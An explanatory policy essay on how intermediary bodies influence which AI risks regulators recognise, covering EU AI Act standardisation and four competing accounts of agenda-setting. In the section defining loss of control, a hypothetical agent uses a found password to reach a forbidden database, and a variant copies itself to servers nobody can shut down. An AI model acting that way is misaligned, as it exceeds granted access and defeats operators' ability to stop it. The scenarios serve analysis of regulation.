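# How trade associations, standards bodies and professional societies shape which AI risks regulators recognize

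## Intermediary bodies, consultations and two kinds of AI risk

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) ask the public for views and leave much of the technical detail to others. A large share of the replies, and nearly all of that detail, comes from intermediary bodies, which are organisations that stand between the state and firms or experts. Trade associations speak for companies, professional societies speak for individual practitioners, and standards bodies run committees that agree technical specifications. A recurring suspicion is that these bodies steer regulators towards problems that companies already know how to manage, such as discrimination, inaccurate output and breaches of privacy, and away from the possibility that AI systems escape human control.

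### Who pays, who votes and what each body wants

Companies fund a trade association, choose its board and expect it to represent their shared interests, usually in rules that cost less and are more predictable. One example is KI Bundesverband, the German AI association. Its board includes Robert Kilian, who co-wrote a paper on AI standards (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. *Making digital regulation work*, a piece on the policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates these interests. It calls for a much lighter regulatory burden on European companies and for "balanced technical standards". These requests concern cost and process. An association can ask for lighter duties without taking a view on which hazards they should cover, so a request for less regulation does not by itself show which risks the association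 thinks regulators should recognize.

The members of a professional society are individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and other computing professionals, is funded by their dues and by income from conferences and publications. Members elect its officers, but volunteers on policy committees write its statements to governments, and the membership does not vote on each one. Such a society wants regulators to draw on its members' expertise and to respect the profession's own codes of conduct. Many members work for AI companies, so the society is not necessarily independent of the industry even if it does not rely on company funding.

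The most important standards bodies for European AI law are CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, drafts the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. National members pay fees and earn money by selling the standards. The European Commission (the EU's executive) adds grants, and employers usually pay for the experts' time. The organisations want regulators to ask them to write a standard and later to cite it in law.

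Only national members can vote in CEN, so companies have no vote at European level (CEN-CENELEC, *Structure and governance*). A standard needs at least 71 percent of the weighted votes to be adopted, as Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* explains. Three organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups and trade unions may submit an opinion during the final vote but cannot vote, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. For standards that the Commission has requested, a 2022 regulation allows only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to make certain decisions. CEN-CENELEC began applying this rule in July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC 2023).

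These rules reveal little about who writes the standards. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, the experts in a working group reach agreement first, and the convenor judges whether there is consensus. Experts join the group through their national body. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued in *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) that companies make up most of national bodies' membership and bring more resources than civil society groups can. It also complained that JTC 21 did not publish the names of its experts. The mix of experts on the committee later came up in a case before the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

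These types can overlap. IEEE is a professional society of engineers, but it also publishes technical standards, and when it does so it acts as a standards body.

### How a consultation runs and how a standard gains legal force

A consultation is a government's public request for written views before it decides on a rule or policy. Officials publish a paper with questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer. The officials then issue a summary, which typically counts the respondents and groups their answers by theme, and after that a draft rule, which legislators may still amend. A risk can drop out at any of these points. Officials may not ask about it, respondents may not mention it, officials may group it under a broader heading in the summary, or drafters may read about it and leave it out. Respondents are responsible for the omission only when none of them mentions the risk.

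The AI Act went through this process, with the Commission publishing a white paper for comment in February 2020 and proposing the law in April 2021. CEN and CENELEC responded to the white paper, and they cite the recommendations in their response as one reason for creating JTC 21. The organisations that now write standards for the Act therefore advised on the policy before the law existed.

EU legislators modelled the Act on product safety law rather than on earlier digital laws such as the data protection regulation, a choice that *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* examines. In product safety law, the statute sets general requirements and leaves the technical means to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but firms that follow them are legally presumed to comply.

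The sequence, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it out, starts with a standardisation request that fixes which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act the Commission asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
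- quality management
- conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking a system against the law

JTC 21 drafts the standard with Commission officials observing, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from the presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

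The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal. For the three months in between, the standard was complete but carried no presumption of conformity.

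Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a committee leaves a hazard out of a standard, any legal duty to deal with it survives, but firms lose the cheap and safe way of showing that they have met that duty. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. However, the standards now being prepared cover only high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses such as hiring or law enforcement where failure can seriously hurt people. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not give firms the presumption.

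Delays give the standards bodies unplanned influence. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, its recitals referred to the late preparation of the standards. In October the Commission proposed to overhaul the standards system, with firmer deadlines, fallback specifications if standards do not arrive, and stronger obligations to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree.

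### Compliance harm and loss of control

A compliance harm is a harm, such as discrimination, a privacy breach or an injury from a product, that the law already names and that a firm can address by documented procedure. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

The second term, loss of control, has no settled meaning among specialists. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be, whether control or merely oversight is lost, and whether it could be regained. They propose sorting scenarios into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm and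 is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. The definition used here starts at the bounded degree, because people can readily reverse a deviation.

Three cases test where the border runs.

The first example is a program that ranks job applicants and marks down women who have career gaps. Discrimination law already covers the result. The vendor can compare scores by sex, correct the training data, keep records and have a person review rejections. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as a key example of high-risk use and biased decisions as one reason why standards matter. This is a compliance harm, meaning that a recognised procedure exists for dealing with it. The harm may still be serious, and the paperwork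 may not cure it. The employer remains in control because it can switch the program off.

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could contribute to an enormous number of deaths, and lawmakers often group this danger with loss of control as a catastrophic risk. But in the weapons case, a person chooses the aim and uses the model to pursue it. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, classifies weapons under misuse and loss of control under malfunctions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The weapons case also fits poorly among compliance harms. Criminal law covers the weapon-maker's offence, and a developer can document its tests and safeguards, but in many places no established duty connects the developer's safeguards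 to that offence. This risk is best treated as a separate category, catastrophic misuse, because a regulator that requires developers to test for weapons assistance has recognised a catastrophic risk but may still have done nothing about loss of control.

The hardest case is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a company sets an agent to repair a program and denies it access to the customer database, but the agent finds an employee's password in a file, logs in and finishes the job. The company has lost control on a plain reading of a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, because the bill's definition, which Stix and colleagues reprint, includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". On the definition used here, the company has not lost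 control, provided that staff notice and change the password. It would have lost control if the agent had meanwhile copied itself to servers that nobody could find or shut down.

The agent also read customer data without permission, so the company could log the same episode as a privacy breach. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes and remedies stand out and others are overlooked. Framing the episode as a breach points to better password storage as the remedy, while framing it as an early sign of loss of control points to tests of whether agents keep to restrictions and whether operators can stop them in time. Both descriptions are true, so an intermediary body can shift a regulator's attention without saying anything false.

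Counting how often consultation responses use the phrase "loss of control" would also be misleading. Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found that the phrase can mean unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity and a skid in car safety. A count could therefore include responses that aren't about the AI risk, and it would miss any that describe that risk at length without using the term.

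"Near-term", "compliance" and "catastrophic" describe different properties of a risk, though they often appear as synonyms in this debate. "Near-term" refers to when a harm occurs, "compliance" to whether law and procedure already cover it, and "catastrophic" to its size. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a near-term problem that few laws name. A defect in software shared by thousands of hospitals could kill on a large scale and still be an ordinary matter of product law. Loss of control may come soon or late, and in its bounded form it may stop well short of catastrophe for humanity. So a body that urges regulators to concentrate on near-term risks is not necessarily asking them to ignore loss of control.

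### Five steps of recognition

Recognition here means how far regulators have taken up a risk. It has five steps: naming the risk, defining it, attaching a duty to it, setting a test and enforcing the duty.

Diesel exhaust shows all of them. European rules on car emissions began in 1970 with carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons, and named nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only in 1977. Regulators defined the quantity to be measured as the oxides together, expressed as an equivalent amount of nitrogen dioxide. The duty was to stay within a limit, which the Euro 6 rules of the 2010s set at 80 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car. For the test, laboratories ran the car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers. Enforcement failed. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only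 during them. The company had sold millions of such cars in Europe, and European authorities had not caught it. The EU has since added tests on the road.

Europe's rules had therefore recognised the risk almost completely, but the air was still much dirtier than the rules implied. The example is relevant because the different bodies act at different stages. Trade associations and professional societies mostly try to influence what a law names, defines and requires, while standards committees decide much of what counts as passing the test.

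Loss of control has already passed the first step in some places, so it would be too simple to ask only whether regulators have heard of it. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must report. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists it as a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of those models.

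### What would count as narrowing

Narrowing means that a body reduces the range of risks a regulator considers, compared with what its members or comparable respondents would have raised. The comparison is necessary because every submission is narrow when measured against all the dangers anyone has imagined, even a sensible one from a hospital association about diagnostic errors.

An intermediary body's response to a consultation can fairly be compared with its members' own submissions. If several AI companies discuss loss of control but their association omits it when answering the same questions, the association has told the regulator less about that risk than its members did. The response can also be compared with what similar respondents said in the same consultation, which helps when members submitted nothing themselves. A body's silence does not count against it if the questions excluded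 the subject. Similarly, the Commission chose the ten areas in its standards request, so JTC 21 does not narrow them by keeping to its instructions.

Showing that a body's omission narrowed the risks a regulator recognized requires both a gap between the body and its baseline and some trace of that gap in what the regulator went on to name, define, require, test or enforce. The trace is needed because officials may read a hundred submissions that never mention loss of control and regulate it anyway.

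Calling the narrowing systematic is a stronger claim still. The gap would have to run in the same direction for most bodies of a given kind, across several consultations and more than one jurisdiction, even where officials had expressly asked about loss of control. It would also have to remain after accounting for the date of the consultation and the remit of the body. The cause could be commercial interest, habit or something else. Evidence against the claim would include trade associations that raise loss of control about as often as their members do, or a professional society or standards committee that raises it with a regulator when nobody else has.

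## Four accounts of what these bodies do to the risk agenda

Researchers and campaigners disagree about how intermediary bodies affect the range of risks that regulators consider, and their explanations fall into four groups. In the narrowing account, these bodies, especially trade associations, filter out risks that their members cannot agree on or do not want regulated. In the reverse-pull account, AI companies talk up the danger of human extinction to draw regulators away from harms that their products already cause. In the procedure account, questionnaires, official mandates and the habits of legal drafting determine which risks stay on the agenda, and who lobbies matters little. In the proportion account, these bodies do stress discrimination, privacy and accuracy, but they are right to, because those harms are well documented and lie within the bodies' competence.

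### Narrowing

The premises of the narrowing account come from several separate literatures. Put together, they run like this:

1. An association speaks for its members only where they agree.
2. Members agree most easily on duties that they already meet.
3. Companies already have procedures for compliance harms, and few of them have procedures for loss of control.
4. Regulators lack information about AI and get much of it from industry.
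5. Regulators rarely notice what an association leaves out.

It would follow that regulators consider fewer risks than the association's members could have told them about.

The premise about agreement rests on the differing interests of an association's members. A broad association may include a company that trains the most capable models, a bank that uses them for customer service and a firm that sells recruitment software. All of them can accept a duty to check for discrimination, because they already employ lawyers who deal with it. A duty to show that operators can shut down a model would apply only to the developer, which may not want it. The other members have no reason to use the association's influence to support such a duty, so whoever drafts the submission can avoid a quarrel by leaving it out.

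Interviews from early 2024 give this account some support. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, about how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. One expert described industry consensus as "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. But two experts at European think tanks said that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions. If so, an association's silence may reflect what its biggest members want, and calling their view a consensus gives it undeserved authority.

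A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending on compliance while forcing competitors to catch up. Companies can also influence how regulators measure a harm. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the supreme test of ethical AI, although it barely touches the problems that the technology creates. This example concerns present harms, so narrowing can also happen within the category of compliance harm, when a number that a company can report replaces a broad worry about jobs and inequality.

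Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described how regulated organisations can in effect supply much of a law's content. US civil rights law banned discrimination in employment but left employers much room to decide what compliance involved. They responded with written policies, complaint procedures and diversity training. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the related argument that AI safety practices such as evaluations, open-source model releases and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. If a company's own test came to define what it means to control a model, a regulator could name loss of control as a risk and still end up with a narrow rule.

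*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law paper, offers a simple explanation for why officials would accept a partial picture. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies that have it, and those companies have their own interests.

Political scientists have a more general model of such dependence. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target that must follow the rules, and an intermediary that may provide expertise, help with implementation or monitor the target. A standards committee fits the role of intermediary well, but a trade association fits it less well because the targets create and fund it. That difference matters because, according to *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal), intermediaries pursue diverse goals and much depends on who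 selects them and how. Applied to AI, this suggests that the risk agenda should narrow most in trade associations and least in professional societies, whose members pay their own dues.

The claim that regulators overlook omissions goes back to the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that power has two faces. One is visible when people fight over a decision and somebody wins. The other, which they called nondecision-making, operates earlier, when a group relies on prevailing values and procedures to keep an awkward issue from coming up for decision. Wei and colleagues cite the pair for agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts raised most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews.

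A weakness of the concept is that a decision nobody took leaves few records, so a suspicious investigator can find nondecisions everywhere. Bachrach and Baratz were still defending the idea against a critic in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). Members' own submissions reduce this problem, because they can show that someone in the industry thought the missing subject was worth raising.

The most doubtful premise is perhaps that few companies have procedures for loss of control, because the few that do include the developers of the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling severe risks from its models as they grow more capable. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements of this kind effectively set the agenda for regulation. If companies want laws that copy what they already do, these developers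 should want laws about catastrophic risk. A defender of the narrowing account can answer that such developers are a small minority in any broad association. That answer can be tested, because it implies that an association made up only of such developers should raise loss of control and a broad one should not.

Public comments also suggest that industry has less control over the information regulators receive than theory predicts. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal dockets related to AI (a docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information). At equal length, comments from trade associations and coalitions contained about 1.7 times as many citations as comments from individual businesses. They cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government documents at 2.3 times,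 but research articles at about the same rate. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses did, so an official who reads the whole docket will find better sources on the science than those the trade associations provide. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

Those citing habits do fit the narrowing account in another way. An association that argues mainly from statutes and government reports will tend to discuss harms that those documents already name. This is a guess, because Tran and colleagues counted sources and did not record which risks the comments discussed. Their study also covers only comments, not meetings or lobbying. Wei and colleagues report that industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023,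 and that industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI that year. Outsiders cannot easily check which risks came up in those conversations.

Much of the evidence on lobbying concerns weak rules rather than rules that cover too few risks. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and they most feared regulation that was too weak, or none. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

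*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, covers European lobbying that also sought weaker rules. It describes a network of associations, think tanks and consultancies, many with funding from large technology companies, that repeatedly said EU rules would damage innovation and competitiveness. During the debate on the AI Act, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned that the EU could fall further behind the United States and China. Some of the groups deny that funders decide their positions. ACT, an association of app developers that gets most of its money from Apple, told SOMO that the suggestion was "false and misleading". Even if SOMO is right that the groups coordinated, their message was not about which risks to regulate.

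In interviews, three experts told Wei and colleagues that companies have pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems. Hiring and lending are two such uses, and their harms are mostly compliance harms. The risk of losing control of a model depends largely on what it can do and how much freedom its operators give it, whatever the use. A law that regulates only uses could therefore miss this risk, even if no lobbyist had ever mentioned loss of control.

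### Reverse pull

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, sees the opposite danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking with calls for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found another way to put off regulation. In early 2023, EU politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of information, and binding rules on these harms threatened the companies' profits. Executives then began to warn that AI could wipe out civilisation. According to Kayser-Bril, these warnings made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies building AI could keep it in check.

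According to Kayser-Bril, the strategy worked. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that US companies had designed. Some months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The argument does not require a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. An opinion piece in the magazine *Undark* argues that companies have a motive, because warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products do now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a version of the argument that does not depend on motive. Researchers who work on present harms fear that the focus on existential risk draws money, talent and official attention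 away from them.

Parts of the history do not fit this account. Kayser-Bril writes that policymakers used to take AI risk to mean proven risk, and points to a 2016 US government document and a 2021 Commission document that do not mention societal collapse. But Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, note that the US National Intelligence Council included "runaway AI" among existential risks in a 2021 report on global trends, two years before the open letters. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but so did leading scientists, and a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published it. A desire to protect company profits cannot explain all of those signatures.

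The account also depends on attention being zero-sum, so that more concern about extinction means less about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this is true of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

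Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up probability and importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

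The existential-risk headlines changed the ratings as follows. The adjusted p-value, which is corrected for the number of hypotheses, is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
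| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

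Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harms is negative. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely.

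If anything, the February result points the other way, since reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, says that concern about one AI risk generally goes together with concern about others. The February increase fits that view, but by June it was indistinguishable from zero, so the experiments support the view only weakly.

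These results may not carry over to regulators. Participants rated each kind of outcome separately and could give them all high scores, whereas a government office with a dozen staff has to choose what to work on. Reading five headlines once is also unlike months of meetings with chief executives. Hoes made a qualified claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The reverse-pull account could therefore still hold for institutions, but its supporters need evidence about institutions to support it.

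*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of how industry argues against regulation. The researchers coded 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They identified 249 instances of tactics that help industry capture regulation, and 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify them. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. National interest and competitiveness came next. Existential risk is not among the 11, although the sample covers the British summit of November 2023, which followed months of public argument about it.

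Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry and had no reason to spare it. But their coding involved a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers of each article had chosen identical tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles. They also might not have seen a chief executive's warning about extinction as an argument against regulation, even if it had that effect.

Kayser-Bril writes about executives, so applying the account to trade associations requires an assumption about what associations do. Perhaps they repeat the executives' warnings, in which case their submissions should contain many of them. Or perhaps executives warn in public while associations oppose binding duties in private. Wei and colleagues do note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In this second case, an association's silence about loss of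 control would fit both reverse pull and narrowing. Only what happens to the rules on present harms could distinguish the two, because reverse pull requires those rules to weaken as attention to extinction grows.

### Procedure

A consultation would filter risks even if nobody lobbied, because officials choose the questions, sort the answers and write the draft. A consumer ministry, for example, will ask about risks to consumers. The drafters then need wording that a court can apply, a party who can bear the duty and a legal power to impose it. Discrimination is easy to include because earlier laws define it, but loss of control may be left out because it has no settled definition. On this account, the final text would be much the same whoever had replied.

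Research on US rulemaking gives the account some support. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will survive a court challenge while keeping their freedom to decide. Other studies that Tran and colleagues cite found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what final rules contained.

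The evidence is mixed. Yackee and colleagues, whose work Tran and colleagues also review, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's figures are consistent with this, since about a third of the citations accompanied a change. None of this research looks specifically at which AI risks survive. Comments on a proposed rule also arrive after an agency has decided what the proposal is about, so they are a poor place to look for power over the agenda.

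The AI Act shows more directly how a legal form can exclude a risk. While EU legislators were still negotiating the Act, Sætra and Danaher pointed out that it rests on the assumption that the gravity of a risk depends on the area in which people deploy the system. They thought this insufficient for understanding all AI risk. Software that ranks job applicants fits easily into a list of sensitive areas, but a general-purpose agent that evades shutdown has no obvious place there, because it might be doing almost any job at the time. Standards committees inherit this structure when they draft standards to meet the Commission's request. A thesis on filtering in the EU AI Act examines how much of this exclusion drafting alone explains.

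An obvious difficulty is that somebody chose the procedure. SOMO, relying on an interview with Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, traces the Act's product-safety design to an expert group the Commission set up in 2018. By SOMO's count, 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the technology industry. Bachrach and Baratz would have called the choice of procedure an exercise of power. A European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the period before any draft exists may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like.

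But a group's membership does not show what caused the Commission's decision. The EU had regulated products through harmonised standards since the 1980s, long before the expert group met, and officials may simply have used a method they knew. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator.

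SOMO's complaint that the product-safety approach paid too little attention to human rights also complicates the contrast between compliance harms and loss of control. If SOMO is right, the procedure has limited attention to discrimination and surveillance as well, and it favours risks that a manufacturer can test for before putting a product on the market.

### Proportion

The proportion account is mainly about what these bodies ought to do. Regulators have limited time, and they should divide it among harms according to how likely and how serious each one is, how good the evidence for it is, and whether anyone knows what to do about it. Biased decisions and privacy breaches happen every day, and people can document them. A body that concentrates on such harms, and on the ones its members understand, therefore helps regulators use their time well.

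A large part of the case is that each body is competent to judge only some risks. An association of insurers can explain how a pricing model might disadvantage people from one district, but it has no special knowledge of whether an AI agent could copy itself to other servers. If it speculated about that in a formal submission, officials would receive a poor opinion that carried the association's authority. The same applies to a standards committee of quality management experts and to a society of lawyers.

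People with no obvious commercial stake hold similar views. Sætra and Danaher quote several academics who objected to the May 2023 statement on extinction. Ryan Calo wanted attention to go to privacy, bias and environmental and social effects because these are "actually happening", while Mark Riedl stressed that funding and attention are limited. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI policy, reports that the UK House of Lords took a similar view. The Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but added that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

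Sætra and Danaher show how one might assess proportion with a risk matrix, a grid that companies use to plot the likelihood of an event against its impact. As an illustration, in 2023 they put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They said that proper analysis could move these points. Their conclusion does not fully support the proportion account. In their example, a chemical company has to prevent spills now and prepare for the day its whole business model fails, and competent managers do both. Proportion in this sense can justify saying more about discrimination than about loss of control, but not leaving loss of control out entirely.

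Some critics wanted existential risk set aside, but *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on risk assessment, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths amounts to an expected million deaths, far more than most documented harms cause. Sceptics answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and Sætra and Danaher accept that exaggerating a risk can lead to precautions whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI agents to be one of the root disagreements between the two camps, from which many of their other disputes follow. People who consider that likelihood negligible will see an association's silence as good judgement, while others will see it as a serious omission.

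The argument from competence also leaves a gap. If every body keeps to its own field and loss of control belongs to nobody's field, regulators will hear about it from no one. Specialised AI safety organisations can fill that gap, and insurers may reasonably leave it to them. But the argument does not excuse an association whose members build the most capable models, because those members know as much about the subject as anyone and the association can ask them. Whether it excuses a professional society of computer scientists depends a good deal on what the society's members worry about, which surveys of AI researchers can help to establish.

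Which risks count as "documented" also changes over time. A body that ignored loss of control in 2020 because there was little evidence would have to reconsider once developers and government testers began to publish incidents. If its submissions stayed the same, proportion to the evidence would no longer explain them.

### What each account predicts

Much of the obvious evidence in consultation records fits several accounts at once. Suppose an association says nothing about loss of control in a consultation about consumer protection. Its members may have avoided the topic, the questions may not have invited it, or the association may have judged it irrelevant. The omission helps distinguish between the accounts if officials asked about loss of control directly and some member companies answered in detail. The procedure account cannot explain the omission in that case, and the proportion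 account cannot easily explain it if the association had frontier developers to consult.

If regulators adopted a final text with a duty on loss of control despite the associations' silence on that risk, that would also count against the narrowing account. Different accounts can also be right about different bodies. The narrowing account could fit broad trade associations, the proportion account a professional society, and the procedure account a standards committee.

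| Account | Submissions | Final texts | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Associations omit loss of control where their members or comparable respondents raise it in answer to the same questions. The gap is widest in associations with a mixed membership. | Rules leave out what the associations left out, and the duties resemble what member companies already do. | Associations stay silent as evidence grows, and start to speak once members have procedures or the law already imposes a duty. |
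| Reverse pull | Companies, and perhaps their associations, give existential risk a prominent place while they resist binding duties on present harms. | Catastrophic risk gains space, often through voluntary measures, and rules on discrimination and similar harms become weaker. | Warnings about extinction increase when binding rules on present harms are near, and fade when duties on catastrophic risk become binding too. |
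| Procedure | Respondents of all kinds follow the questions. When officials ask about loss of control, associations and other respondents discuss it more. | Risks survive if they fit the mandate and the legal form, however many respondents raised them. | Change comes in jumps, when governments issue new mandates, create new institutions or ask new questions. |
| Proportion | Each body stresses documented harms in its own field. Bodies with expertise in advanced AI also raise loss of control. | Duties follow the likelihood and severity of each harm and the quality of the evidence. | Attention to loss of control grows as documented incidents accumulate, without waiting for a legal duty. |

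## What trade associations say when consulted, and how to measure it

Governments publish many consultation responses, so anyone can check whether a trade association raised loss of control and whether its members did. A simple count can mislead because a submission may describe the risk without using the phrase, and because associations may answer different consultations from the respondents an analyst compares them with.

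### Omission, denial, relabelling and assignment

An association that does not ask for a rule on loss of control may have treated the subject in several ways. Most obviously, it may have left the subject out, so that its submission does not describe, under any name, AI systems acting outside anyone's control. An official who reads the submission learns nothing about the risk and cannot tell whether the association considered it.

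In a denial, the association names the risk and then argues that it is remote or unsupported by evidence. That may persuade a regulator to give the risk less weight. But the regulator has now heard of the risk, and can ask for the association's reasons or look for someone who disagrees.

An association relabels the risk when it describes the problem under a heading officials already use, such as cybersecurity or robustness. An invented example is a request that AI agents "stay within the permissions their operators set". Relabelling can help a regulator, because a risk that fits an existing law is easier to act on. But it narrows the agenda if officials then consider only the remedies that usually go with the label.

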